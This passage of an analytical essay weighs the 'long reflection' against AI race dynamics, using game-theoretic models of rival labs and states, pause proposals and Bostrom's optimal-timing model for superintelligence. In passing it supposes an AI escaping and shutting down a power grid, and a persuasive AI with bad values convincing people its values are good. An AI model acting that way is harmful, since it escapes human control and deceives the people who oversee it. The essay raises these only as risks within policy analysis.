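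These sums leave out the danger of the waiting period. If humanity faces a one in a million chance of permanent catastrophe each year, the chance of losing everything over 10,000 years is about one per cent. The expansion of space would put only 0.00018% of the galaxies out of reach in that time, so the expected loss from catastrophe is more than 5,000 times as large. This is a strong reason for Ord to put existential security first. It is also why Dai's doubt about that order matters so much, since the expected loss could far exceed the loss of galaxies if reflection stays dangerous throughout.

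The arithmetic also assumes that a good life counts equally whenever it happens. At a discount rate of one per cent a year, a 1,000-year delay would lose more than 99.9% of the future's value. Bostrom points out that people who care mainly about those already alive have another reason to hurry, because the living will die of old age unless advanced technology arrives in time. Ord's figures also depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. He says there is some evidence against that model, and that the limits would need a new analysis if it is wrong.

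### When waiting pays

Delay would cause only a tiny loss of galaxies, but even a tiny loss is wasted if waiting achieves nothing. MacAskill's argument for waiting is based on *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The argument holds only if later judgement is better than present judgement and the choice is still available by then.

Suppose people have a 30% chance of choosing well if they choose now and a 60% chance if they choose after long reflection, and that a bad choice and a lost choice are equally worthless. Waiting is then better if the chance of still being able to choose later is above 50%, because 60% of 50% is 30%. If reflection raised the chance of choosing well only to 33%, the chance of still being able to choose would have to be above about 91%.

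The evidence that later judgement will be better comes mostly from history. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* argues that people settling space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, that sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and that today they might take factory farming.

Disagreement between moral theories raises the stakes of irreversible choices. On the view that more total welfare is always better, a population of a trillion people with one unit of welfare each has a value of plus one trillion. A "critical level" view subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare before adding up the results, so with a threshold of two, the same population has a value of minus one trillion. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, so filling the galaxy with such people could be very good or very bad.

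However, history is weaker evidence for future moral progress than it looks. One commenter on Dai's post argued that past progress is easy to explain, because machines made slavery less useful and mass media made it more rewarding to look virtuous in public. People still say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. If changes in technology and incentives caused most of the improvement, another thousand years of reflection might not bring more, particularly if people hold back the most radical technologies during that time. Ord and Dai both base their hopes on past moral progress without having identified what caused it.

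A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that a long chain of reasoning will probably go wrong somewhere if nobody checks it against the world. If each step is 95% reliable, a chain of twenty has a 36% chance of being sound throughout. The reader would prefer that people reflect while expanding into space. Ord's version partly answers this objection, because ordinary life continues and people can learn from small experiments. But they could not test settling a galaxy without starting to settle it.

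### Whether reflection has a destination

Another commenter on Dai's post objected that there is no single process called reflection. Two people might both resolve to learn all the relevant facts before they settle their ethics. If one begins with Western philosophy and the other with Eastern, what each reads first will affect how they interpret the rest, and they may end up disagreeing vehemently. Any process is also only a stand-in for what a person cares about, and people who pursue a stand-in to the extreme tend to leave the original aim behind. A student who trains for ten years as a doctor and hates the work can still quit, but someone who decides that only happiness matters, and has machines convert all matter into blissful material, will no longer exist to change course.

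One commenter replied that people have no complete set of "true values" that reflection could fail to find. On this view, people extend their values when they meet unfamiliar circumstances, and can legitimately do so in more than one way. Another commenter, who does not believe in objective moral facts, said that whatever values they reached by a process they endorsed would be their true values, and that if the process was vague, they could choose how to make it specific.

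The objector answered with a puzzle about factoring a very large number. A solver finds the factors 2 and 7, then spends a century looking for more with the best available method and finds none. A helper supplies another correct factor, but then hypnotises the solver into believing that the full answer is 2 × 2. So the best process anyone can think of may miss something crucial, and outside information may either correct it or corrupt it. The second commenter replied that a number has the same factors whatever method people use, whereas they thought ethics had no target beyond the result of the process. That is a fair reply, but few people would endorse values they had acquired under hypnosis, so people still need some way to tell good influences from bad ones.

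The objector thought that several outcomes might be legitimate, and that it may not matter exactly how libertarian a reflective society becomes, as long as it rejects slavery and stays out of cults. Instead of hurrying, the objector suggested not pursuing any set of values too hard, and beginning with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. This advice seems right. Path dependence is a reason not to expect one final answer, and to let many communities think separately. It gives no reason to make present values permanent, because they are also the product of one path through history.

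It also matters who takes part. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that people who join a long reflection will come to see those who disagree as merely unreflective, and lose sympathy for them. The informal process Ord prefers would reduce this danger, but the highly educated would probably still do most of the talking.

### Whether the choice will still be there

The second condition is that the option survives. Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing large-scale future suffering, criticised a common version of the argument, which MichaelA also excerpts. In this version, we should make sure humanity survives and leave the hard moral questions to our descendants, who can decide against settling space if that turns out to be wrong. Gloor replied that wise and careful people will avoid most bad futures anyway if they end up in control, so the futures most worth worrying about are those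 in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. Keeping humanity alive therefore preserves the option only if people willing to use it well are able to do so.

Gloor did not dismiss option value altogether, because some risks would remain even after careful reflection and later people will know more about the world. But his point implies that waiting must preserve people's ability to change course as well as their survival. A rule against extinction alone would permit a dictatorship that kept everyone alive for 10,000 years but never let them change course.

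A reader asked MichaelA how anything short of a totalitarian world government could stop people from taking irreversible steps on their own during a long reflection. MichaelA did not think anyone had a detailed answer, but he took some comfort in thinking that humanity would probably have had to solve much of this problem already to reach a long reflection. Felix Stocker and Hanson object that the solution may itself require irreversible choices, for instance about global government.

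The chance that an option survives a delay also depends on who is waiting. If all of humanity delays settling space by a thousand years, nearly every galaxy now within reach will still be reachable. But a firm with a rival and a three-week deadline cannot count on its option staying open for even a month.

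## The case that rivals cannot afford to wait

If the firm with the three-week deadline declined to launch until its researchers had worked out whether the copies can suffer, its rival would launch anyway. By the time the careful firm reached a conclusion, it might have too little of the market for its conclusion to matter. According to this argument against unilateral restraint, a firm that pauses to reflect leaves the decision to firms that do not, so its restraint does nothing to improve how the decision is made.

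If taking time to reflect means losing a decision to a careless rival, even a conscientious firm has a moral reason to hurry. Suppose the firm would choose well 60% of the time after long reflection and 45% of the time in a rush, while the rival would choose well 30% of the time. Waiting would then leave a 30% chance of a good choice, because the rival would make it, and rushing would leave a 45% chance, so the firm should rush.

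But the rival may be making the same calculation about the firm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an article from October 2026, points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and they probably disagree at least as much about what is right. If two equally careful firms each think the other is careless, both will rush, and both will get 45% when they could have had 60%.

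### What firms and security writers argue

Anthropic has applied the argument to itself. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company that a single lab could pause immediately, but this would only change which lab leads, without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing. They would probably welcome a slowdown that gave everyone more time, and expected Anthropic to join one if the other leading developers verifiably did so. But a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition that also cited competitive pressure. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that no lab felt able to slow down alone.

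National-security writers make the same case about states. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein (2026) complains that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China. He thinks the American lead rests mainly on better access to computing power, and that China is determined to close that gap. A pause without China would therefore use up an advantage that may not last anyway. Goldstein still wants governments and firms to attempt a collective agreement, though he thinks it is unlikely to succeed.

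*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute's evidence was that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the technology.

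*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.) A country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a factor for how intense the rivalry is. With a factor of one, a country at 100 that faces a rival at 90 has a security of 10. If it pauses while the rival reaches 110, its security falls to −10. Under this formula, pausing alone can never make a country more secure, but only because the formula has no term for the harm a mistake could do.

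### A two-player model

Including that loss changes the answer. Suppose two rivals face a morally difficult decision, with a prize of 100 at stake. If both wait until they have thought it through, or if both rush, they split the prize evenly. If only one rushes, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A rushed choice goes wrong with probability *q* if only one side rushes, and with a higher probability *q′* if both do. A mistake reduces each side's payoff by *L*, whoever makes it.

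Rushing alone then has an expected payoff of 90 − *qL*, compared with 50 for waiting together, so rushing alone gives the higher payoff when *qL* is below 40. The table uses *L* = 100, *q* = 0.3 and *q′* = 0.5, and each cell gives A's expected payoff followed by B's.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | −20, 60 |
| **A rushes** | 60, −20 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If the other waits, rushing gives 60 instead of 50, and if the other rushes, rushing gives 0 instead of −20. So both rush and end up with nothing, although they could have had 50 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to wait does not help unless somebody can enforce it, because each side gains by breaking it.

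Now suppose that haste is more dangerous, with *q* = 0.5 and *q′* = 0.7.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | −40, 40 |
| **A rushes** | 40, −40 | −20, −20 |

Rushing against a rival that waits now gives 40 instead of 50, so neither side wants to break a mutual wait. But a side that waits alone still does worst, so a side that expects the other to rush will rush too. This is an *assurance game*, or stag hunt. Mutual waiting and mutual rushing are both stable, depending on whether the sides trust each other. With these numbers, a side should wait if it thinks the chance of the other waiting is more than two thirds.

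Making the mistake worse has the same effect as making it more likely. With the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *L* is below about 133 and an assurance game when *L* is between 133 and 200. Above 200, each side does better to wait even if the other rushes, because the extra risk from a second rushed choice outweighs the larger share of the prize.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach the same kind of threshold for two countries. They work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In their model, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

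(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

where *A* and *B* are the values of finishing first and second, *x* is a cautious country's chance of beating a hasty one, and *c* is the shared cost of the risks from haste. If finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second, and *x* is 0.1, the threshold is again 40.

In another version, the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Mutual caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Rivals may therefore find an agreement easier to keep while AGI seems far off than when it seems imminent.

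Some people think the stakes of superintelligence already make the race to build it an assurance game. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) compares building it alone with nobody building it. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make mutual restraint stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. A reader replied that leaders might value victory more than the post assumes, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

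Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons to fear a race. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, then racing towards it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. In the two-player model, a larger prize would come with a larger *L*. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the size of the prize as sufficient reason to race, but it does not show whether the prize or *L* grows faster.

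### Whether rivals trust each other

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to suggest that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did. But the answers fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well, because there too both sides prefer mutual waiting to mutual rushing. It would have been more revealing to ask whether they would keep to a pause that everyone else was keeping if they could secretly break it. Favaro and Clark suspect that many would not, since they describe the incentive to defect quietly as enormous.

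Outsiders also doubt the firms' sincerity. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (Scientific American, 2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he did not consider Anthropic's proposal a genuine call to slow down, and that there was no chance of a slowdown anyway. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Quartz cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had retreated from a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. In an assurance game, these suspicions do harm even if unfair, because a firm that expects its rivals to rush has good reason to rush too.

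In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm fears that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

People who say that restraint hands the decision to a rival usually assume that the rival's behaviour is fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, visible restraint could make them less likely to. In the assurance game above, if a firm held back for a while and its rival's confidence that it would keep waiting rose from 60% to 70%, the rival would have sufficient reason to wait too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would still race and take the payoff of 60.

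Rivals are also rarely evenly matched. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are equal, the winner takes everything and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the result depends on how the perceived harm of catastrophe compares with the value of a safe victory. The formulas make racing the only stable outcome if the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. But when one state is well ahead, there is also a range of perceived harm in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

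*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar with human players. They responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This is only weak evidence about how states would act, because players in a simple game have far less to lose than governments. Still, it gives a careful front-runner some reason to worry about how trailing rivals will respond to a pause.

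### Why knowing more about a rival can make things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) found that better information can make a race more dangerous, even though it seems an obvious cure for mistrust. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is high, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

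A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the value is above 1.

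If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, which is *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. A team that knows its rival is just behind will therefore take hardly any precautions. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
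|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. But public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and skill matters little. Adding teams usually increases the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which, above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

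The same reasoning can apply to moral deliberation, with time spent thinking in place of safety and a grave moral mistake in place of disaster. A firm that learns its rival is a month behind can spend most of that month thinking, but it has no time to spare if it learns they are level.

However, in Armstrong and colleagues' model each team chooses only once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, which means moving no faster than safety research. At moderate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, and at high levels racing is no longer stable.

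In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down until its still-racing rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The loss is small partly because the example lies near the upper end of that range, but the example still shows that slowing down alone need not be ruinous.

In this model secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until launch may build up a lasting lead before its rival notices. This conflicts less with the older result than it seems to, because the two concern different kinds of information. A firm that knows how far its rival has got can judge how much care it must sacrifice to win, while a firm that knows whether its rival is holding back can reward restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot start again, even the second kind of information can backfire, because quick detection tempts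 each firm to wait for the other to stop first. At middling levels of trust, a little more transparency can therefore prevent an otherwise possible early stop, and only much faster detection makes it possible again.

### Mistakes the players do not feel

Whether rivals can wait therefore depends heavily on how bad they believe a mistake would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of the harm have been rising since 2023, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But this evidence is mainly about losing control of AI, and a state can also make a terrible moral mistake with AI that does exactly what it was told.

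Moral mistakes can also go unnoticed. A developer will probably find out if its AI system escapes and shuts down a power grid, but if millions of copies suffer while they do their work well, the developer may see only good profits. It will then act as though *L* were close to zero, however large the true figure is. People usually raise their estimate of the danger after an accident, but after an unnoticed moral mistake they may lower it, because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

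Other moral mistakes are easy to recognize but mostly harm someone other than the firms that make them. Suppose the copies would lose 1,000 from a mistake and each firm would lose only 20, through lawsuits and lost goodwill. With *q* = 0.5, a firm that rushes alone expects to lose 10 from mistakes and end up with 80, far more than the 50 it would get from waiting. If the firms lost nothing from mistakes, each would get 50 whether both waited or both rushed, so neither would have a selfish reason to want an agreement. More trust between the firms would not help the copies in that case.

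Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the same cost, and mention as a limitation that one country might be better able to shift the risks onto others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

The argument against waiting is stronger for some moral questions than for others. A state would know if it had lost its share of space, so it has a selfish reason to seek a deal with its rivals beforehand. A mistake about which values to give AI would be harder to detect, since a persuasive system with bad values might convince people that its values were good. The argument is strongest for questions about possibly conscious workers, who would bear most of the harm and have no say in the decision.

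If a firm's owners cared about the copies' suffering even a tenth as much as about their own losses, they would add 100 to *L*, and rushing alone would no longer be worthwhile. A law making firms liable for the suffering they cause could have the same effect, but a court would first have to establish that the copies had suffered, and nobody knows how to do that.

A fine for the act of launching before an independent inquiry itself would avoid this difficulty. Suppose mistakes still cost each firm only 20, with *q* = 0.5 and *q′* = 0.7. A fine of 40 would make waiting the better choice whatever the other firm did, and nobody would have to know in advance what the inquiry would find. A government could impose such a fine on two firms in its own country, but two rival states have no government above them that could do the same.

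## The case that a long delay would do harm

A world government could fine states that launched too early. It could also enforce a long reflection worldwide, which some critics think would be worse than the race. Their objections would apply even if every rival were willing to wait.

### A government strong enough to stop change

Robin Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) starts from the claim that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small, coordinated choices can add up within a few decades to something that could be reversed only at enormous cost. For example, nobody decided that whole cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding those cities now would be ruinously expensive.

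An authority that prevented every gradual change of this sort for centuries would have to control much of what ordinary people build, buy and teach their children, whereas preventing a nuclear war requires restraining only a few governments. Hanson thinks such an authority really would deserve the name "world government".

He also expects the delay to change what people want. After generations in which little happened except debate about values, many would see a static world as proper and even ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, such as 90% of the population, slightly more than a tenth could prolong it forever and lock in their preference for a static world.

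But as Ord told Dai, the long reflection would hold back only radical steps. This answers much of Hanson's first point, since nobody would have to stop cities from spreading. In a passage of *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, Ord had also asked for only the minimum binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He warned there that a world state with a single point of control might itself lock in bad values.

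Some radical steps, however, consist of many small ones. Ord's examples in *The Precipice* include the genetic improvement of human biology, which parents might carry out one embryo at a time. An authority trying to delay this would have to monitor fertility clinics everywhere. Developers may likewise reach superintelligence through a long series of upgrades, none of which looks radical. Enforcement could also become harder with time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) mentions the possibility that a pause lasts until people can run dangerous systems on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control those systems.

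Hanson's point about the veto almost entirely holds despite Ord's reply, because it depends on the rule for ending the delay and hardly at all on how much the delay forbids. Bostrom describes how a delay could go on indefinitely even if nobody wanted it to be permanent. People may resolve to end it but balk each time the moment comes, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. The people in charge may also always be healthy adults who would personally gain from waiting a few more decades, with others like them taking their place when those decades are over.

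An expiry date would help if extending the delay, rather than ending it, required a large majority. It would also make it easier to end the delay too early, which is one of Dai's fears.

A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suspects that the real disagreement is about values. Hanson has described a future society of emulated human brains that would contain very little of what people now value, and the commenter thinks Hanson does not find that future undesirable. Someone who does not strongly want present values to steer the future has little reason to want a long reflection. This may explain some of Hanson's hostility, but his argument does not depend on his values, because people who care a great deal about the future have just as much reason to fear a delay that cannot end.

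Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think more about especially important actions. That is fairly close to what Ord says he means. They differ mostly on how long this should last, since Ord would ideally like thousands of years.

### Settling the questions in order to postpone them

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Felix Stocker, 2020) objects that the plan is circular, because people would have to decide questions before the reflection that they were meant to discuss during it. Stocker asked whether humanity could remove existential risks without first making momentous and irreversible decisions. He thought this would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or one dominant power, with the authority to stop people from pursuing their own rational interests. The EA Forum's summary of the objection adds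 decisions about space settlement and cognitive enhancement.

Suppose several states want to stop anyone from sending probes to other stars until humanity has agreed who may own those stars. Somebody would have to patrol the solar system with weapons that can stop a launch. Whoever does this will be in the best position to claim the stars later, so enforcing the delay would partly decide who owns them before humanity has agreed.

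Ord's reply to Hanson does not help here, because spreading through the galaxy is one of the few things Ord wants to delay. A better defence is that early decisions need not be as permanent as the ones they postpone. States can leave a ten-year treaty when it expires, whereas nobody could easily leave a world state that had the only army. Stocker's objection is therefore strong if the delay needs a world army and much weaker if renewable treaties and inspectors would be enough, though nobody has shown that they would be enough for thousands of years.

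The order of events is another problem for Ord. He wants humanity to use narrower tools to become secure before it builds superintelligence. Bostrom expects superintelligence itself to be a powerful defence against new bioweapons and other dangers. If narrower tools cannot make humanity secure, people will have to build superintelligence, the largest of the radical steps, before they reach the stage at which they planned to think about it.

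### Whether people would think worse

Even a delay with harmless institutions might defeat its own purpose. The 2022 essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who hold back physical progress may also become worse at moral reasoning.

The essay gives two reasons to doubt the objection that building a better engine teaches nobody what is right. First, some moral truths may depend closely on facts, so that people understand the value of autonomy partly by seeing what happens when they give each other freedom. Second, engineering trains and rewards useful habits, such as following a chain of logic and listening to new arguments, and it raises the status of logical thinking even among non-engineers. The essay counts competition as a further check on bad thinking.

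The effect on politics might be worse. In a growing economy, most people can become richer without taking anything from anyone else. Without growth, each group can gain only what another loses, and moral argument becomes a way to claim a larger share. A landowner who sets out to prove that landowners deserve more, for example, has already chosen his conclusion. Even if ten billion people argued like this for centuries, they might make very little moral progress.

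One safeguard MacAskill suggested in *What We Owe the Future* was to discourage lying and brainwashing, especially among the powerful. The essay replies that subtler faults cause much of the damage, as when researchers rerun an analysis until it gives the answer their colleagues want.

Another of MacAskill's safeguards was fairly free migration, which would give some evidence about where life is better. But a society that raises hardly any children may be slightly more pleasant than its neighbour and attract the neighbour's children once they grow up, even though it would die out if the neighbour also raised so few. MacAskill also considered capping each country's population to stop any one country from dominating the others. Once the most attractive country reached its cap, nobody could move there, and migration would no longer show how attractive it was.

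A commenter on the essay suggests that people who grow up during a long reflection might care about different things, for better or worse. Many people become dedicated altruists out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world, but by then people would have solved the most urgent problems or put them on hold.

The evidence for the critique is thin. Its main example is Japan in the sakoku era, when the country largely shut out foreigners. The essay's author knows of no great advance Japan made in that period. But one isolated country is weak evidence about a planet that has deliberately set time aside to think.

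Ord's reply is also stronger against this argument than against Hanson's or Stocker's. The essay assumes harsh limits on growth but acknowledges that a better version of the proposal might not have them. If vaccines and trains keep improving, engineers will still have problems to solve and people can still get richer together.

The objection applies again if the delay is very long. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 400 million times as large after a thousand years, which is hard to imagine without resources from far beyond the Earth. Ordinary growth could continue through a century of reflection, but probably not through 10,000 years of it. The essay concludes that people should reflect while they settle other galaxies, but its argument supports only the weaker claim that they should keep solving practical problems while they reflect.

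### The people who die waiting

Delay also harms people who would have lived if superintelligence had arrived sooner. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it, so the timing of the operation matters a great deal.

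His working paper counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In the simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

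(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The limit falls to 33% if success would add only 20 years to people's lives.

People could also launch later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year. Let *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so that the chance after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Expected remaining life is then longest with a launch after

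*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the expression in brackets is about 1.07. The best delay is about 0.67 years, or eight months, and the risk at launch is still 18.6%.

This is a startling risk to accept after such a short wait, but people also die during a delay. The first year of delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, or about two percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay also loses about 2% of people. The gain and the loss nearly cancel at the start. As the risk falls, cutting it by another tenth lowers it by fewer percentage points, while people keep dying at the same rate.

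The formula gives these delays for other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, most of it can be done without a long delay. If it is very slow, people die during the delay while safety improves little.

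The best delay also depends on other assumptions. In the eight-month example, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of life count for less. With the same discounting, the best delay drops to zero if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. The best date also differs between people, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than healthy people with comfortable lives.

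In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best pause comes just after AGI becomes available and lasts for months or a few years. Until AGI exists, researchers can test their safety methods only on weaker systems. After that, they can study it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, perhaps another year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. It can even be worth speeding up development before AGI to reach this productive period sooner.

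He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and adds that the models alone do not justify any particular policy. A badly run pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for precautions, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up, whereas an international ban could become permanent. But he puts current leads at a few months, shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his models.

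### Adding moral mistakes

In these models, a launch can go wrong only by killing people. It would count as a success even if everyone lived for 1,400 years on the labour of suffering machines, or if the first country to launch kept all of space for itself forever. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future generations and digital minds with moral status. In the comments on the paper, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

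A rough extension of the eight-month example shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose a launch also has a 30% chance of locking in a moral mistake that makes the future worthless, and that each year of deliberation reduces this chance by 1% of its current value. If the loss is as bad for existing people as death, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.3 years. The delay is still short because a yearly death rate of 2.5% outweighs the slow moral progress.

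The result changes much more if the aim is to protect humanity's whole future. Each death during the wait is still a tragedy, but humanity loses its future only if it goes extinct or civilisation collapses for good. Suppose, ignoring everything else, that the chance of this is 0.1% a year during the wait.

| What a year of waiting costs | Catastrophe only | Catastrophe and moral mistake |
|---|---|---|
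| 2.5% of existing people die | 8 months | 2.3 years |
| 0.1% chance of losing humanity's future | 29 years | about 120 years |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the yearly risk from waiting is 1% instead of 0.1%, the 120 years shrink to about 12. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) also took humanity's point of view, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to take. So concern for the long-run future does not automatically justify centuries of delay.

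The best delay also depends on the rate of moral progress. With the yearly danger back at 0.1%, the best delay is about 34 years if deliberation cuts the chance of a moral mistake by only 0.1% a year instead of 1%. It is about 26 years if the critics are right that a long delay slowly makes people's judgement worse, so that the chance of a mistake rises by 0.1% a year. Safety researchers can run tests, and in one of Bostrom's models a failed test is a reason to wait longer. Nobody has a comparable test for moral mistakes, so people would find it hard to tell whether another decade of deliberation was helping.

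Ord's long reflection would allow medicine to improve, which would weaken the case for hurrying even if only existing people counted. If medicine had already cut death rates by 90% without superintelligence, the original formula would give a delay of about 24 years instead of eight months.

The extended model also assumes that the launch itself fixes the moral choices. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several choices that people might lock in after AGI arrives, such as a permanent world government, the legal treatment of digital beings and the division of space. It suggests that people could postpone such decisions. If they could use superintelligence to cure diseases while leaving space unclaimed, they could take time to deliberate without letting sick people die in the meantime. Postponement would help the firm's possibly conscious workers much less, because they would start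 work on the day of the launch.

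## The case for letting AI compete while people deliberate

Christiano's proposal would let the race and the reflection go on at the same time, while keeping the winner of the race from settling what the reflection concludes. He explains it with two rivals, Alice and Bob, who disagree about what is worth doing. They could call a truce until they have worked it out. But the truce would have to cover any economic activity that might give one of them an advantage later, as well as fighting, and Christiano thinks that is a lot to ask. So they go on competing, but through AI:

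1. Alice and Bob each hand over their earning, defence and bargaining to AI systems that do what they intend.
2. The systems gather *flexible influence*, such as money, computing power and security, which is useful for almost any purpose. Each tries to keep its owner's share of the total from shrinking.
3. Alice and Bob live fairly ordinary lives, shielded from the competition, and think and argue at human speed.
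4. Once they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell their AI systems how to use the influence.

Alice's own efforts would matter so little compared with her AI's that she would lose almost nothing by spending her days on philosophy. If the decoupling were complete, who was winning would have no effect on her conclusions, and she could take as long as she needed to reach them without changing her share of the world's resources.

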